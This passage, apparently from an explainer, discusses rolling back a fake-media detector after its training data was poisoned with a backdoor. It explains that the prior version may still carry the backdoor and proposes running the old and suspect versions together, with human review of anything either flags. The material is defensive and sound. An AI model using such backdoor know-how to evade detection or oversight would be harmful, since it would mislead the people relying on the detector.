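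The previous version may not be safe to restore. In the earlier example of a poisoned dataset, going back from version 6 to version 5 would have left the backdoor in place. The company would have needed to restore version 4, which would probably miss more fakes from new generators. By testing old versions on each month's new fakes, the owner of a detector could learn in advance how many more a restored version would miss.

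If the loss is too great, the owner could use the old version for automatic decisions and keep the suspect one only for extra warnings. A person reviews any file that either version flags as fake. A backdoor that makes the suspect version classify fakes as real can't cancel the old version's warnings, and the suspect version can still flag new fakes that the old one misses. Reviewers will have to handle more false alarms until the developer retrains the detector without the bad data.
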